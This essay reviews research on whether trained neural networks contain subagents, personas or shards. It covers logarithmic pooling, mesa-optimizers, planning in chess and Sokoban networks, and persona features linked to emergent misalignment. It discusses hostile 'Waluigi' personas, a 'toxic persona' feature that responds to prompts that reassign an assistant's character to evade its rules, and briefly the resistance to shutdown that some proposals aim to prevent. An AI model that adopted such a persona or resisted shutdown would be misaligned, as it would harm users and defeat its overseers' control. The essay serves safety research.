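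A reviewer, writing on the same page as the essay, wanted to know whether trained neural networks or bacteria contain subagents. The reviewer saw such investigations as the eventual real test, but thought the theory probably needed more work first. In particular, the essay deals only with choices between outcomes that are certain, and Wentworth left the extension to uncertainty as an open problem.

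### Would the committee last?

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether a committee with vetoes would remain one. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that its members would do better by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. Their example uses the authors' own names and a larger menu:

| Member | Worst | Fourth | Third | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Sausage |
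| David | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose each agrees to allow the swap he used to veto. If the two swaps happen equally often, the pair end up with pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before, so both are better off.

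One swap could be offered much more often than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell make the agreement random. Each man gives up his veto with some probability, and the two probabilities are chosen to keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. Whenever both vetoes lapse, the pair have a complete ranking, with sausage at the top, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and an ordinary utility function describes their preferences. The general claim is that systems with gaps like these in their preferences have an incentive to fill them.

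Wentworth and Lorell point out a tension in their own argument. The members choose myopically, judging each swap without considering later ones, yet they sign an agreement purely for its later benefits. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could still be realistic if something other than the members, such as a designer, evolution or gradient descent, sets the preferences beforehand. The argument also assumes that the members have the same beliefs about which offers will come.

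In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that it considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which is to turn down any option that some member ranks below the current one. A system could instead compare whole plans. Suppose John and David have mushroom, can swap it for anchovy, and could then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom is a bad plan because both would rather end up with pepperoni. If they rule out only such plans, they may finish with either anchovy or pepperoni, and they never have to decide which is better. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems to support the view that a system can keep incomplete preferences without choosing plans that are worse by its own standards.

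The dispute matters in practice because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. It also affects what we can learn about subagents from behaviour. If training did fill the gaps in a network's preferences, its choices would fit a single utility function and the network would count as a committee of one under the committee method, even if several separate processes inside it had produced those choices. Conversely, a network with one decision process and some gaps in its preferences would count as a committee of two or more.

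### Subagents as probability distributions

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it is not much like a committee that accepts and rejects swaps. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning) offers a theory of subagents designed for systems that output probabilities.

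In their theory, an agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. The idea comes from active inference, in which agents predict the observations they prefer and then act to bring them about. An agent that likes cats, for example, would assign a high probability to seeing itself stroke one. The agent's welfare from an outcome o is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that outcome, log Pᵢ(o), so its welfare is higher when something it considered likely happens.

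Several agents combine into a larger one by logarithmic pooling. Each member i has a weight βᵢ, and the weights sum to one. To find the combined probability of an outcome, raise each member's probability to the power of its weight, multiply the results together, and divide by a constant Z that makes the probabilities of all the outcomes sum to one:

P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ

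With two members of equal weight, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities and then rescaling. A member can nearly veto an outcome by giving it a probability close to zero. Linear pooling, the main alternative, takes a weighted average of the probabilities. This is equivalent to picking one member at random and using its probabilities, so no member has a veto.

Logarithmic pooling suits neural networks because of how they produce probabilities. A language model's last layer gives each token a score, called a logit. An operation called softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. Exponentiating turns sums into products, so if we write the scores as a sum of contributions, the output is a logarithmic pool of the distributions those contributions define. The theory's main difficulty is that the same scores can be written as a sum in infinitely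 many ways.

### When pooling benefits every member

Lee and colleagues want to distinguish stable groups from ones in which some members would be better off alone. They define the welfare gap of member i as

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

The first term is the member's average welfare when outcomes come from the pool, and the second is its average welfare when they come from its own distribution. A positive gap means that the member gains by joining. An equivalent formula is

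Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is, and KL measures how far the pool departs from what the member expected. To gain, a member must be more uncertain than the pool, by enough to make up for that departure.

With only two outcomes, a group in which everyone gains is impossible. If member i gives "yes" the probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gap simplifies to

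Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) · log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

A member that favours "yes" therefore gains only if the pool gives "yes" a higher probability than the member does, and likewise for "no". But the pool's probability always lies between the members' probabilities. If two members with equal weights give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives it about 0.79. The first member gains about 0.08 and the second loses about 0.25 (these and all the figures below use natural logarithms). If the two members instead give "yes" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, both lose.

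Linear pooling can't benefit everyone either, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions produces one with higher entropy than the originals have on average. The entropy terms therefore sum to a loss across the group, and the departure terms can only add to that loss, so at least one member must be worse off.

With three or more outcomes and logarithmic pooling, it becomes possible for everyone to gain. Lee and colleagues prove this with members that agree on a likely default and have different unlikely alternatives. Suppose two friends usually eat at the same café. One of them goes to a noodle bar 5% of the time and almost never to a taco stall, and the other does the reverse:

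| Outcome | Noodle-bar friend | Taco-stall friend | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.949875 | 0.949875 | 0.9948 |
| Noodle bar | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.0026 |
| Taco stall | 0.000125 | 0.05 | 0.0026 |

Each friend nearly vetoes the other's alternative, so the pool gives the café a probability of more than 99%. Each friend's welfare gap is about +0.117.

This is a strange sense of "better off". Both friends count as gaining because the café, which each considered likely, is now almost certain, even though they have almost lost the alternatives that distinguished them. By this measure, anyone who has a favourite would do best if it happened every time, even if their own distribution includes some variety. Lee and colleagues justify using log probability on the grounds that language models are trained to maximise it. But training maximises the log probability that the whole network gives to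 its training text, whereas a welfare gap scores outcomes from the pool against one member's own distribution. Training doesn't directly reward a network for making that gap positive.

### Any output can be divided in any number of ways

Theorem 11 of the paper does not require the members to gain. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is a logarithmic pool of distinct members, and there can be any number of them from two up. The pooling weights can be anything, provided that at least two are above zero. Since softmax never outputs a probability of zero, the theorem applies to the output of any ordinary language model, including one with random parameters.

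The proof constructs the members by choosing all but one freely, then calculating the last so that the pool equals the output P. With two members of equal weight, the last is proportional to P²/P₁, where P₁ is the member already chosen. If P₁ assigns an outcome more probability than P does, the last member assigns it correspondingly less.

If a network outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three tokens, that output can be split into two members, the first of which is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Squaring each output probability and dividing by the first member's probability for that token gives (0.357, 0.45, 0.4), which rescales to the second member, (0.296, 0.373, 0.331). Pooling the two members recovers the original output. Multiplying their probabilities for each token and taking square roots gives about (0.455, 0.273, 0.182), and dividing by the sum, 0.910, gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

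If we instead choose (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) as one member, its partner is (0.767, 0.184, 0.049), and the two pool to the same output as before. In this division, one subagent strongly favours the first token and the other favours the third. In the earlier division, one favours the first token and the other only slightly prefers the second. An observer who sees only the output has no reason to prefer either division.

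We can also choose one of the subagents in advance. Someone who suspected that the network secretly favoured the third token could start with the member (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The other member is then (0.734, 0.264, 0.001), and the pool is again (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Theorem 12 extends this to several members chosen in advance. If the third token were the start of a threat, we could describe this network, or any other network that can output that token, as containing a malicious subagent that a benign one holds in check.

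These examples cover a single output, but a language model produces a different distribution for every prompt. Lee and colleagues analyse one step at a time, and applying their method to every prompt leaves the division just as arbitrary. For any two language models that use the same tokens and always give each of them some probability, we can calculate, for every prompt, the partner that one would need to reproduce the other's output. In this sense, every such language model contains every other as a subagent.

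"Has subagents" is therefore a trivial description if a subagent is just a member of some logarithmic pool. It also fails the prediction requirement, because to find the partner's distribution on a new prompt, we need to know the network's output on that prompt, which is what a useful description should predict.

### Does it help to require that every member gains?

A natural repair is to count a division only if every member has a positive welfare gap. Neither of the first two divisions of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) passes:

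| Division | Member | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.320 |
| A | (0.296, 0.373, 0.331) | −0.032 |
| B | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | −0.275 |
| B | (0.767, 0.184, 0.049) | −0.580 |

The gap for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for example, is the sum of each token's change in probability times the logarithm of the member's own probability for that token. The changes are −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, and the logarithms are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303, so the gap is 0.071 − 0.161 − 0.230 = −0.320. This member loses because the pool moves probability from its most likely token to less likely ones.

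The requirement therefore excludes many divisions, and some outputs have no division that meets it. No division of a two-outcome distribution passes, as the earlier formula shows, and neither does any division of a uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability. Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of members can't form a beneficial group under any positive weights, using members that are each almost certain of a different outcome.

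But if one division passes, others do too. The paper doesn't state this, but it follows from a result in its appendix. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fixed pool, a member's welfare gap changes continuously with its distribution, so a gap above zero stays above zero when the distribution changes slightly. We can always change two members in ways that cancel out in the pool. With equal weights, for example, we can multiply one member's probability for some outcome by a number close to one, divide the other's by the same number, and rescale both distributions. The product of their probabilities changes only by a constant factor, so the pool stays the same. If the number is close enough to one, both members still gain.

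In the café example, if we multiply the first friend's probability for the noodle bar by 1.2, divide the second friend's by 1.2, and rescale, the first friend goes there about 5.9% of the time instead of 5%. The pool is exactly the same, and the gaps are about +0.135 and +0.117. Any factor from 1.01 to 1.1 would also work, so everyone gains in infinitely many divisions. The requirement narrows the choice of subagents but doesn't determine a single set, so two researchers can apply it correctly and still disagree about what the subagents are.

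If these divisions differ only slightly, it is reasonable to treat them as the same one. Subagents would then be approximate, and someone would have to specify how different two divisions must be before they count as rivals. The theory doesn't guarantee that all the beneficial divisions of an output are similar enough to count as one. It also doesn't fix the number of members. Lee and colleagues show that when a member of a beneficial group splits into two smaller members, the pool can stay the same while one of the new members loses. Whether a group counts as beneficial can therefore depend on how finely we divide it.

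The paper also proves that, for most small alterations, we can't pass the test by making several slightly altered copies of the output and calling them subagents, because at least one copy fails to gain. The theorem leaves out alterations that are uncorrelated with the logarithm of the output's probabilities, and some of these do work. Suppose a network gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each. The members (0.9775, 0.0164, 0.0060) and (0.9775, 0.0060, 0.0164) pool to this output with equal weights, and each has a gap of about +0.006. Smaller changes of the same kind also leave both with a positive gap. Both members agree with the network almost completely, so it would be odd to say we had discovered two agents inside it. Language models often produce outputs with one dominant token, for instance when completing a familiar phrase.

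### What the theory claims about networks

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the Waluigi effect, the observation that training a model to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. The effect is named after the hostile counterpart of Luigi, a friendly video-game character. They suppose that a model's output is a pool of personas, one of which is helpful, and ask what happens if that persona's weight increases while the output hardly changes.

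Some other change in the weights has to compensate. If the permitted change in the output is small enough, either personas that agree with the helpful one must lose weight, or personas that oppose it must gain weight. Two personas oppose each other when their log probabilities tend to move in opposite directions across outcomes. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small change to the model, bringing out an opposing persona and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes by more than reinforcing the helpful persona alone. This result is a first-order approximation, which holds for small changes.

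Both results start from a given division, and whether it contains an opposing persona depends on which division we choose. The output (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is a pool of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.767, 0.184, 0.049), which rank the three tokens in opposite orders. It is also a pool of (0.55, 0.28, 0.17) and (0.449, 0.318, 0.233), which rank them in the same order. The mathematics applies equally to both divisions, so showing that a particular network has a hostile persona that could emerge would require evidence from the network itself.

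Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline, and state that the members of a division need not be interpretable to people or identifiable as a circuit or persona inside a trained model. They use words such as "persona" as heuristic names for components of the probability model. They conclude only that if a network has components that combine in this way, those components obey the theorems.

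The intervention requirement then has nothing to apply to, because a member of a pool needn't correspond to anything a researcher could patch or remove. A stronger definition could require that it does. The researcher would first identify a candidate part from the weights or activations, then work out what it contributes to the logits on one set of prompts. To call the part a subagent, the researcher would have to predict correctly what it contributes on new prompts, and what the network would output there without it. Unlike the partner in Lee and colleagues' recipe, a member proposed this way could turn out not to exist.

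## Has a subagent been found inside a trained network?

To count as a subagent, a component of a network would need its own goal-directed computation, selecting among options according to how well they serve some goal. It would also need enough independence for its goal to differ from any goal the rest of the network has. Changing the component should also change the network's behaviour in ways that follow from the component's goal. In the company with two departments, closing the finance department should lower prices, because finance was the one that wanted them high.

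No candidate so far clearly meets all three conditions. The closest are planning mechanisms in game-playing networks, characters that language models adopt, and voices that seem to argue with each other in the text that reasoning models write.

### Networks that run a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave safety researchers a vocabulary for planning inside networks. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

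This objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

The definition is mechanistic, in that a network has a mesa-objective only if it uses the objective to choose between options. This excludes bricks and most image classifiers. It also excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve its behavioural objective. They concede that even a brick arguably has one, in the same trivial way that every deterministic policy maximises some utility function.

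Hubinger and colleagues also use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network, described by the kind of algorithm it runs, and warn readers not to confuse it with "subagent". They hoped the term would replace the older "optimization daemon", which they thought made people imagine something too much like a person. In 2019 they could point to networks with built-in search, such as TreeQN, but had no clear case of a network that had learned to plan towards a goal without built-in search.

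### Looking ahead in chess

Five years later, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such a case in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a separate search program. They studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it has one position for each of the 64 squares on the board. The obvious place to start looking for a future move is therefore the square where the piece will land.

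Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that Leela got wrong, as well as those that a weaker version of the network could solve. About 22,500 puzzles remained, which probably required some calculation. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information stored at h4, although nothing happens there for two more turns.

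They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, overwriting the most damaging other square reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

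The information travels partly through one attention head, a component of an attention step, which often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting that connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

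This is good evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. A search would also compare different lines, and Jenner and colleagues did not test for that. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The behaviour varied greatly between positions.

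*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the look-ahead tests on a set of "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. It concludes that learned priors (expectations from training about which moves are good) override look-ahead.

Two methods of choosing a move can disagree while serving the same goal, so this disagreement doesn't show that the network contains a calculating subagent and an impulsive one. A player who works out a winning sacrifice and then loses their nerve wanted to win the whole time. To show that the priors were a subagent, a researcher would have to find an outcome other than winning and show that the priors favour whichever moves would bring it about.

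### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player must push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network called a DRC, which learns the game by reinforcement learning and has no built-in model of what its moves will do. A typical DRC has about 1.3 million weights and three layers. Each layer has a memory that stores a set of numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates these memories three times before each move.

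Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict from each square's activations whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, and similar probes for the player's movements. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

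To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probes' vectors to its activations to make it take the long one, and used random vectors of similar size as a comparison. The table shows how often it then solved the level by the long route:

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
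|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between runs, but the probe vectors clearly did better.

It was harder to show that the network evaluates its plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching, which requires generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found a plan that influenced the network's moves, and their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no representation of how good a plan was and concluded, with low confidence, that the network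 does not search. Bush and colleagues thought the network's method strongly resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, although their evidence for evaluation consisted mostly of examples.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping group, reached a bolder conclusion after reading the plan directly from the network's memory, without probes. The memory has 96 channels, each with one value per square, and 59 of them hold information about future paths. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step caused a 57.6% drop in the proportion of levels solved, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the 59, chosen at random, still caused a 41.3%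 drop.

They then traced how the weights build a plan. Some weights extend a path one square at a time. If the path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative. Where two routes conflict, their activations suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. The account also worked outside the training conditions, which included only 10-by-10 boards. The network solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

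Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that its path activations serve as a learned value function, a score for how good each move would be. The second claim is disputable, partly because of their own findings. The network lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so longer routes should score lower, but the activations don't record length. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Someone who reads "explicitly represented objective" strictly could say that the network has a procedure that tends to find good routes, but no objective that it uses to find them.

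Even if the network does search, its planner is a poor candidate for a subagent. It serves the same goal as the network's overall behaviour, and nothing else in the network appears to pursue a different one, so there is little reason to distinguish the planner from the network as a whole. The competing routes aren't subagents either, because they are options the network chooses between. The case for subagents would be stronger if a network had two planners that extended paths towards different kinds of target, and if strengthening one made the network pursue that planner's goal on new levels.

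### Personas in language models

Language models come closer to having parts with different goals, because the same model can be helpful under one prompt and malicious under another. Researchers call the character a model adopts its persona. Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors, a method for studying personas. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain description of a trait. An automated procedure produces two contrasting groups of activations and subtracts the average of one from the average of the other. Researchers can then use the difference as a steering vector to strengthen or suppress the trait.

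Other work found personas while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in GPT-4o that could produce this effect. The most effective one, number 10, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's training text. It also responds to prompts that try to get around the model's rules by giving the assistant a new character. The paper therefore interprets the feature as representing "a simulated character with consistent traits" and names it the "toxic persona" feature.

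*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also bring misaligned models' rate of such answers back to near its original level. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

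These interventions have large effects of the kind the word "persona" would lead us to expect, but a persona vector isn't a subagent. It is a fixed list of numbers that receives no information and makes no choices. The rest of the network computes what a villain would say.

A persona might still have preferences if we take it to be everything the network does while in character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of language models, describes its map of personas as covering broad character types and leaves the connection between personas and preferences or values for future work. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues investigated that connection in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026).

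The researchers gave Google's Gemma-3-27B many pairs of tasks and recorded which task in each pair it chose to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On tasks not used to train the probe, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87. The probe's direction also influenced choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the probability that the model chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs reduced it to about 1%.

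They had trained this probe only on the model's default assistant character. They then used a prompt to give the model an evil persona, and compared the probe's scores for harmful tasks with its scores for harmless ones on the same topics. As a control, they trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text says. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones:

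| Source of the activations | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, Gemma's activations for harmful tasks were higher along the same direction that had marked the tasks the assistant preferred. The control showed no such reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the change. Steering along this direction also changed choices under all six personas tested, moving the average probability of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%.

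In Gemma, a probe trained on the assistant also weakly predicted the evil persona's preferences. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, even though those utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If each persona had its own separate machinery for preferences, the probe should have failed on the other personas or simply predicted what the assistant would like. A persona in Gemma therefore looks less like a separate agent than like a setting that determines what a partly shared mechanism rates highly. Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single underlying agent with its own preferences behind all the personas, and found no clear evidence of one.

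In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices well, but steering along its direction did not have the effect seen in Gemma. A probe trained on the default assistant also predicted almost nothing about the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. Personas may be more separate in larger models. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the comparison with the sadistic version was between two networks and can't show that one network contains two agents.

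Another problem is that the prompt selected one persona at a time in these experiments. To be subagents of one model, two personas would both have to influence the same output. Logarithmic pooling describes how they would combine if they did, but as we saw, any output can be divided that way whether or not the personas exist.

### Voices in reasoning text

The text that reasoning models write before they answer contains several points of view. It often includes remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right", followed by a new attempt. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models reason better partly because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives.

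Researchers collected reasoning on 8,262 problems from models including DeepSeek-R1, then used another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to count the perspectives in each text and assign each word to one of them. Gemini identified seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a sentence-rewriting task. One proposed new phrases, and another objected when a phrase added something that wasn't in the original. Gemini identified only one perspective in the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning.

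Kim and colleagues checked this method on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. Gemini assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% of the time when there were four. So it can tell different people apart. A harder test would be to give it notes one person wrote while thinking through a problem alone, since people also raise objections to their own ideas. If it found several speakers there, its count for DeepSeek-R1 would be weak evidence of several agents.

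They also ran a steering experiment on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Out of 32,768 features, they chose one that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the feature raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing the feature lowered it to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also made the reasoning more like a conversation, with more questions, changes of approach and disagreement.

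The experiment shows that something associated with surprise helps the model solve these puzzles, but not that the model contains a critic. Strengthening the feature also added almost six explicit checks per problem, so the model may do better because expressions of surprise lead it to check its work. Checking probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis attributed more of the gain to a direct effect than to checking and similar strategies. But the model could improve in either way without containing a critic that has its own goal.

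Training experiments suggest that the conversational style is useful. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning as its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. In another experiment, they first trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues that solved the same problems. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, a Llama model that started with dialogues reached 40% accuracy, compared with about 18% for one that started with monologues.

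The voices are part of the mechanism in the sense that a written objection can cause a later correction, because a language model reads what it has already written before producing each new word. But this happens through the text, over many forward passes, and the same weights produce both the proposal and the objection. Strengthening the surprise feature activated a wider range of personality-related features, but this doesn't show that any particular set of them belongs to a particular voice. Kim and colleagues say they take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

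A more direct test would look for a component that is active when the model produces the critic's objections. If removing it eliminated those objections on new problems but left the proposals intact, the critic's voice would correspond to something in the network. To show that this component was an agent, researchers would also have to identify its goal and use that goal to predict its objections.

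### Is "subagent" the right word?

The best case for the word "subagent" starts with the fact that separate agents can share a lot. A company's sales and finance departments may use the same building, computers and accountant and still want different prices. So finding that personas share a mechanism for rating tasks doesn't settle whether they are subagents. The word also suggests experiments that "feature" does not. A developer who thinks of the toxic persona as a subagent may check whether it finds new ways to influence the output after training has suppressed the old ones. Attributing a goal can also summarize a model's behavior compactly. "It answers as a villain would" predicts the model's replies on many unrelated subjects, which is Dennett's test for a real pattern.

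But plainer words than "subagent" already account for these experiments. If part of the Sokoban network is a planner, editing its plan should send boxes along a different route. If the toxic persona is a feature, strengthening it should make answers worse, and if the evil character is a role, taking it on should change which tasks the model favours. All three happen. If a component is a subagent, it should also find another way to reach its goal when its usual way is blocked. The Sokoban planner comes closest to passing this test, since Bush and colleagues give examples of it adapting its plans when walls appear or disappear in the middle of a level, but it is hardly distinct from the agent as a whole. The experiments on personas and voices did not block a component's usual route to see whether it found another.

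The choice of word also affects what a developer does next. Someone who believes that a model contains a villainous subagent may suppress one feature and conclude that the subagent is gone. Gilg and colleagues found that several unrelated directions in the activations could each predict the model's preferences, so removing one may not be enough. The words "feature" and "role" make it easier to remember that the rest of the network produced most of the behavior and is still there after the feature is suppressed.

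## What is a shard supposed to be?

Calling part of a network a "shard" seems to be a weaker claim than calling it a "subagent", because it could be a shard without having a goal of its own. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people acquire their values. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, describes it as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. David Udell wrote in his 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, that the theory aims to explain how an agent's learned values depend on the rewards it receives.

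Pope and Turner define a shard of value as "the contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025), Jacob Drori tried to turn this definition into something a computer could look for, but he first had to choose meanings for several of its phrases, because each was open to interpretation.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

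A computation is "contextually activated" if it does something on some inputs and little or nothing on others. Nearly every neuron in a simple layer fits this description, because the layer sets negative totals to zero. To apply the definition, a researcher has to decide how much activity counts as active, and how many inputs a computation can be active on and still be contextual. They also have to decide what counts as a context, since the inputs that activate a neuron may have nothing in common that a person could name. Pope and Turner's examples are recognisable situations, such as having juice within reach. If only such situations count, the definition needs a rule for identifying them.

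"Computations" could refer to neurons, weights, directions in the activations, or whole circuits. One early reader asked how many neurons a shard contains, whether the number changes over time, and whether training can move a neuron from one shard to another. The definition doesn't specify any of this. Because the word is plural, a shard may also have several components, and the only criterion for grouping them is a shared history of reward.

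"Downstream of" is a claim about causes. The obvious test is to train the network again without the events in question and see whether the computation still appears. But training adds up a long series of small changes:

θ_T = θ_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T

Here θ_0 stands for the starting weights, Δ_t for the change at step t, and θ_T for the finished weights. Each change depends on the weights at that step, and therefore on all the changes before it, so leaving out one early event would slightly alter every later step. Strictly speaking, then, almost everything in the finished network depends on almost every event. A useful test would need to measure how much a computation depends on an event and set a threshold.

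This phrase also makes being a shard depend partly on how the network was produced. If an engineer set a network's weights by hand and happened to match a trained network's exactly, the two would behave identically, but only the trained one would contain shards. Telling whether a network has shards therefore requires a record of its training as well as its weights, and outside researchers rarely have that record for commercial models.

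The remaining phrase, "similar historical reinforcement events", can be read in more than one way. Suppose a baby drinks juice from a bottle in the kitchen, drinks juice from a cup at a party, and eats a biscuit. If events are similar when the baby does the same thing, only the two drinks belong together, and the baby has a juice shard. If events are similar when the same reward follows, all three belong together because they all taste of sugar, and the baby has a sugar shard. The number of shards in a network will also depend on this choice.

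For language models, the definition of a shard also depends on what counts as reinforcement. Most of their training is next-token prediction, and training by reward comes later. If only reward counts, nothing the model learned from prediction alone is a shard, however strongly it influences behaviour. If prediction also counts, the definition covers nearly everything the model has learned.

### How reward builds a juice shard

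Pope and Turner's account of how shards form is clearer than their definition. In their main example, a baby has a hardwired reward for the taste of sugar but at first has no particular interest in juice. When the baby happens to grab some juice and drink it, the reward strengthens whichever computations were active just beforehand, including those that responded to the sight of the juice and those that moved the arm. These computations are then more likely to activate the next time juice is in front of the baby, and the result is a reflex.

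A common rule for training networks by reward does something similar:

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and η is the step size. The rule changes the weights in whichever direction makes the rewarded action more probable in that situation.

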